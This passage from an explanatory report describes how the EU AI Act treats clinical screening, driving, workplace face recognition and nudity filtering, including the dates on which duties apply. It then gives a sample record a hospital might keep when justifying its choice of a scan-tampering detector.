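The Act gives no error rate or cost ratio and leaves the provider to judge what is "appropriate" and "acceptable". These are value judgements of the kind Rudner described. Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reports in its October 2026 update that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

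The four uses fall under different parts of the law:

| Use | How the Act treats it | When high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical screening | High-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the software | 2 August 2028 |
| Driving | Mostly left to vehicle-approval law, which is due to adopt similar requirements | No date in the Act |
| Workplace face recognition | Depends on what the check is used for | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
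| Nudity filtering | Not on the high-risk list | None |

The workplace entry is the most complicated. The Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification excludes systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a face check at a door would usually fall outside it. But the Act separately lists as high-risk systems that monitor workers' behaviour or help decide whether to end their contracts. An attendance clock that feeds into disciplinary decisions, or a check that suspends couriers, could therefore be high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft guidelines a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. None of this applies to the Serco and Uber Eats cases, which arose in the UK.

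None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator could therefore keep an old face recognition system for years without meeting these duties.

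Some other duties already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans and the rules on staff training in AI took effect in February 2025, and transparency rules followed in August 2026. One of these bans covers using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer can't add that function to its attendance camera.

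Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child-abuse images or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's regulation lists content filters among the possible safeguards. The Act doesn't class a nudity filter as high-risk, but an image generator's legality may depend partly on how often its filter misses such images.

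### What to write down

An operator should write its justification before it tests any products. Otherwise it can adjust the weights until its preferred detector wins. If it changes them later, it should keep the old version and give the reason, as Google DeepMind's researchers did. For the hospital, a short version might look like this, again with invented choices:

| What to record | The hospital's entry |
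|---|---|
| What happens after a flag | A radiologist re-reads the scan without seeing the software's result |
| Who bears each error | Patients bear missed attacks; radiologists bear false alarms, as do patients whose results are late |
| Cost of each error, and the method used | £20,000 per uncaught attack, by pricing outcomes; £10 per false alarm, from wages |
| Range of costs tested | £2,000 to £200,000 per uncaught attack |
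| Attack rate, and the evidence for it | Unknown; no attacks noticed in ten years |
| Error rates, and the images they came from | 27 false alarms per 100,000 everyday photographs; not yet tested on scans |
| Performance against adaptive attackers | Unknown; 3% detection assumed as a bad case |
| Alternatives considered | No detector; tighter control over who can edit scans |
| Limit on harm to any one person | No result delayed by more than a day because of a flag |
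| What would reverse the decision | More than 500 false alarms a year, or running costs above £5,000 |
| Who approved it, and when they will review it | The medical director, with a patient representative; every 12 months |

The entry on what would reverse the decision is the easiest to leave out but probably the most useful, because it gives staff a figure to watch and obliges the hospital to reconsider if the detector flags 600 scans in its first year. The two entries marked "unknown" also belong in the document, because they let a patient, regulator or new medical director see that the hospital chose the detector without knowing how often anyone attacks its scans, and judge whether that was reasonable.
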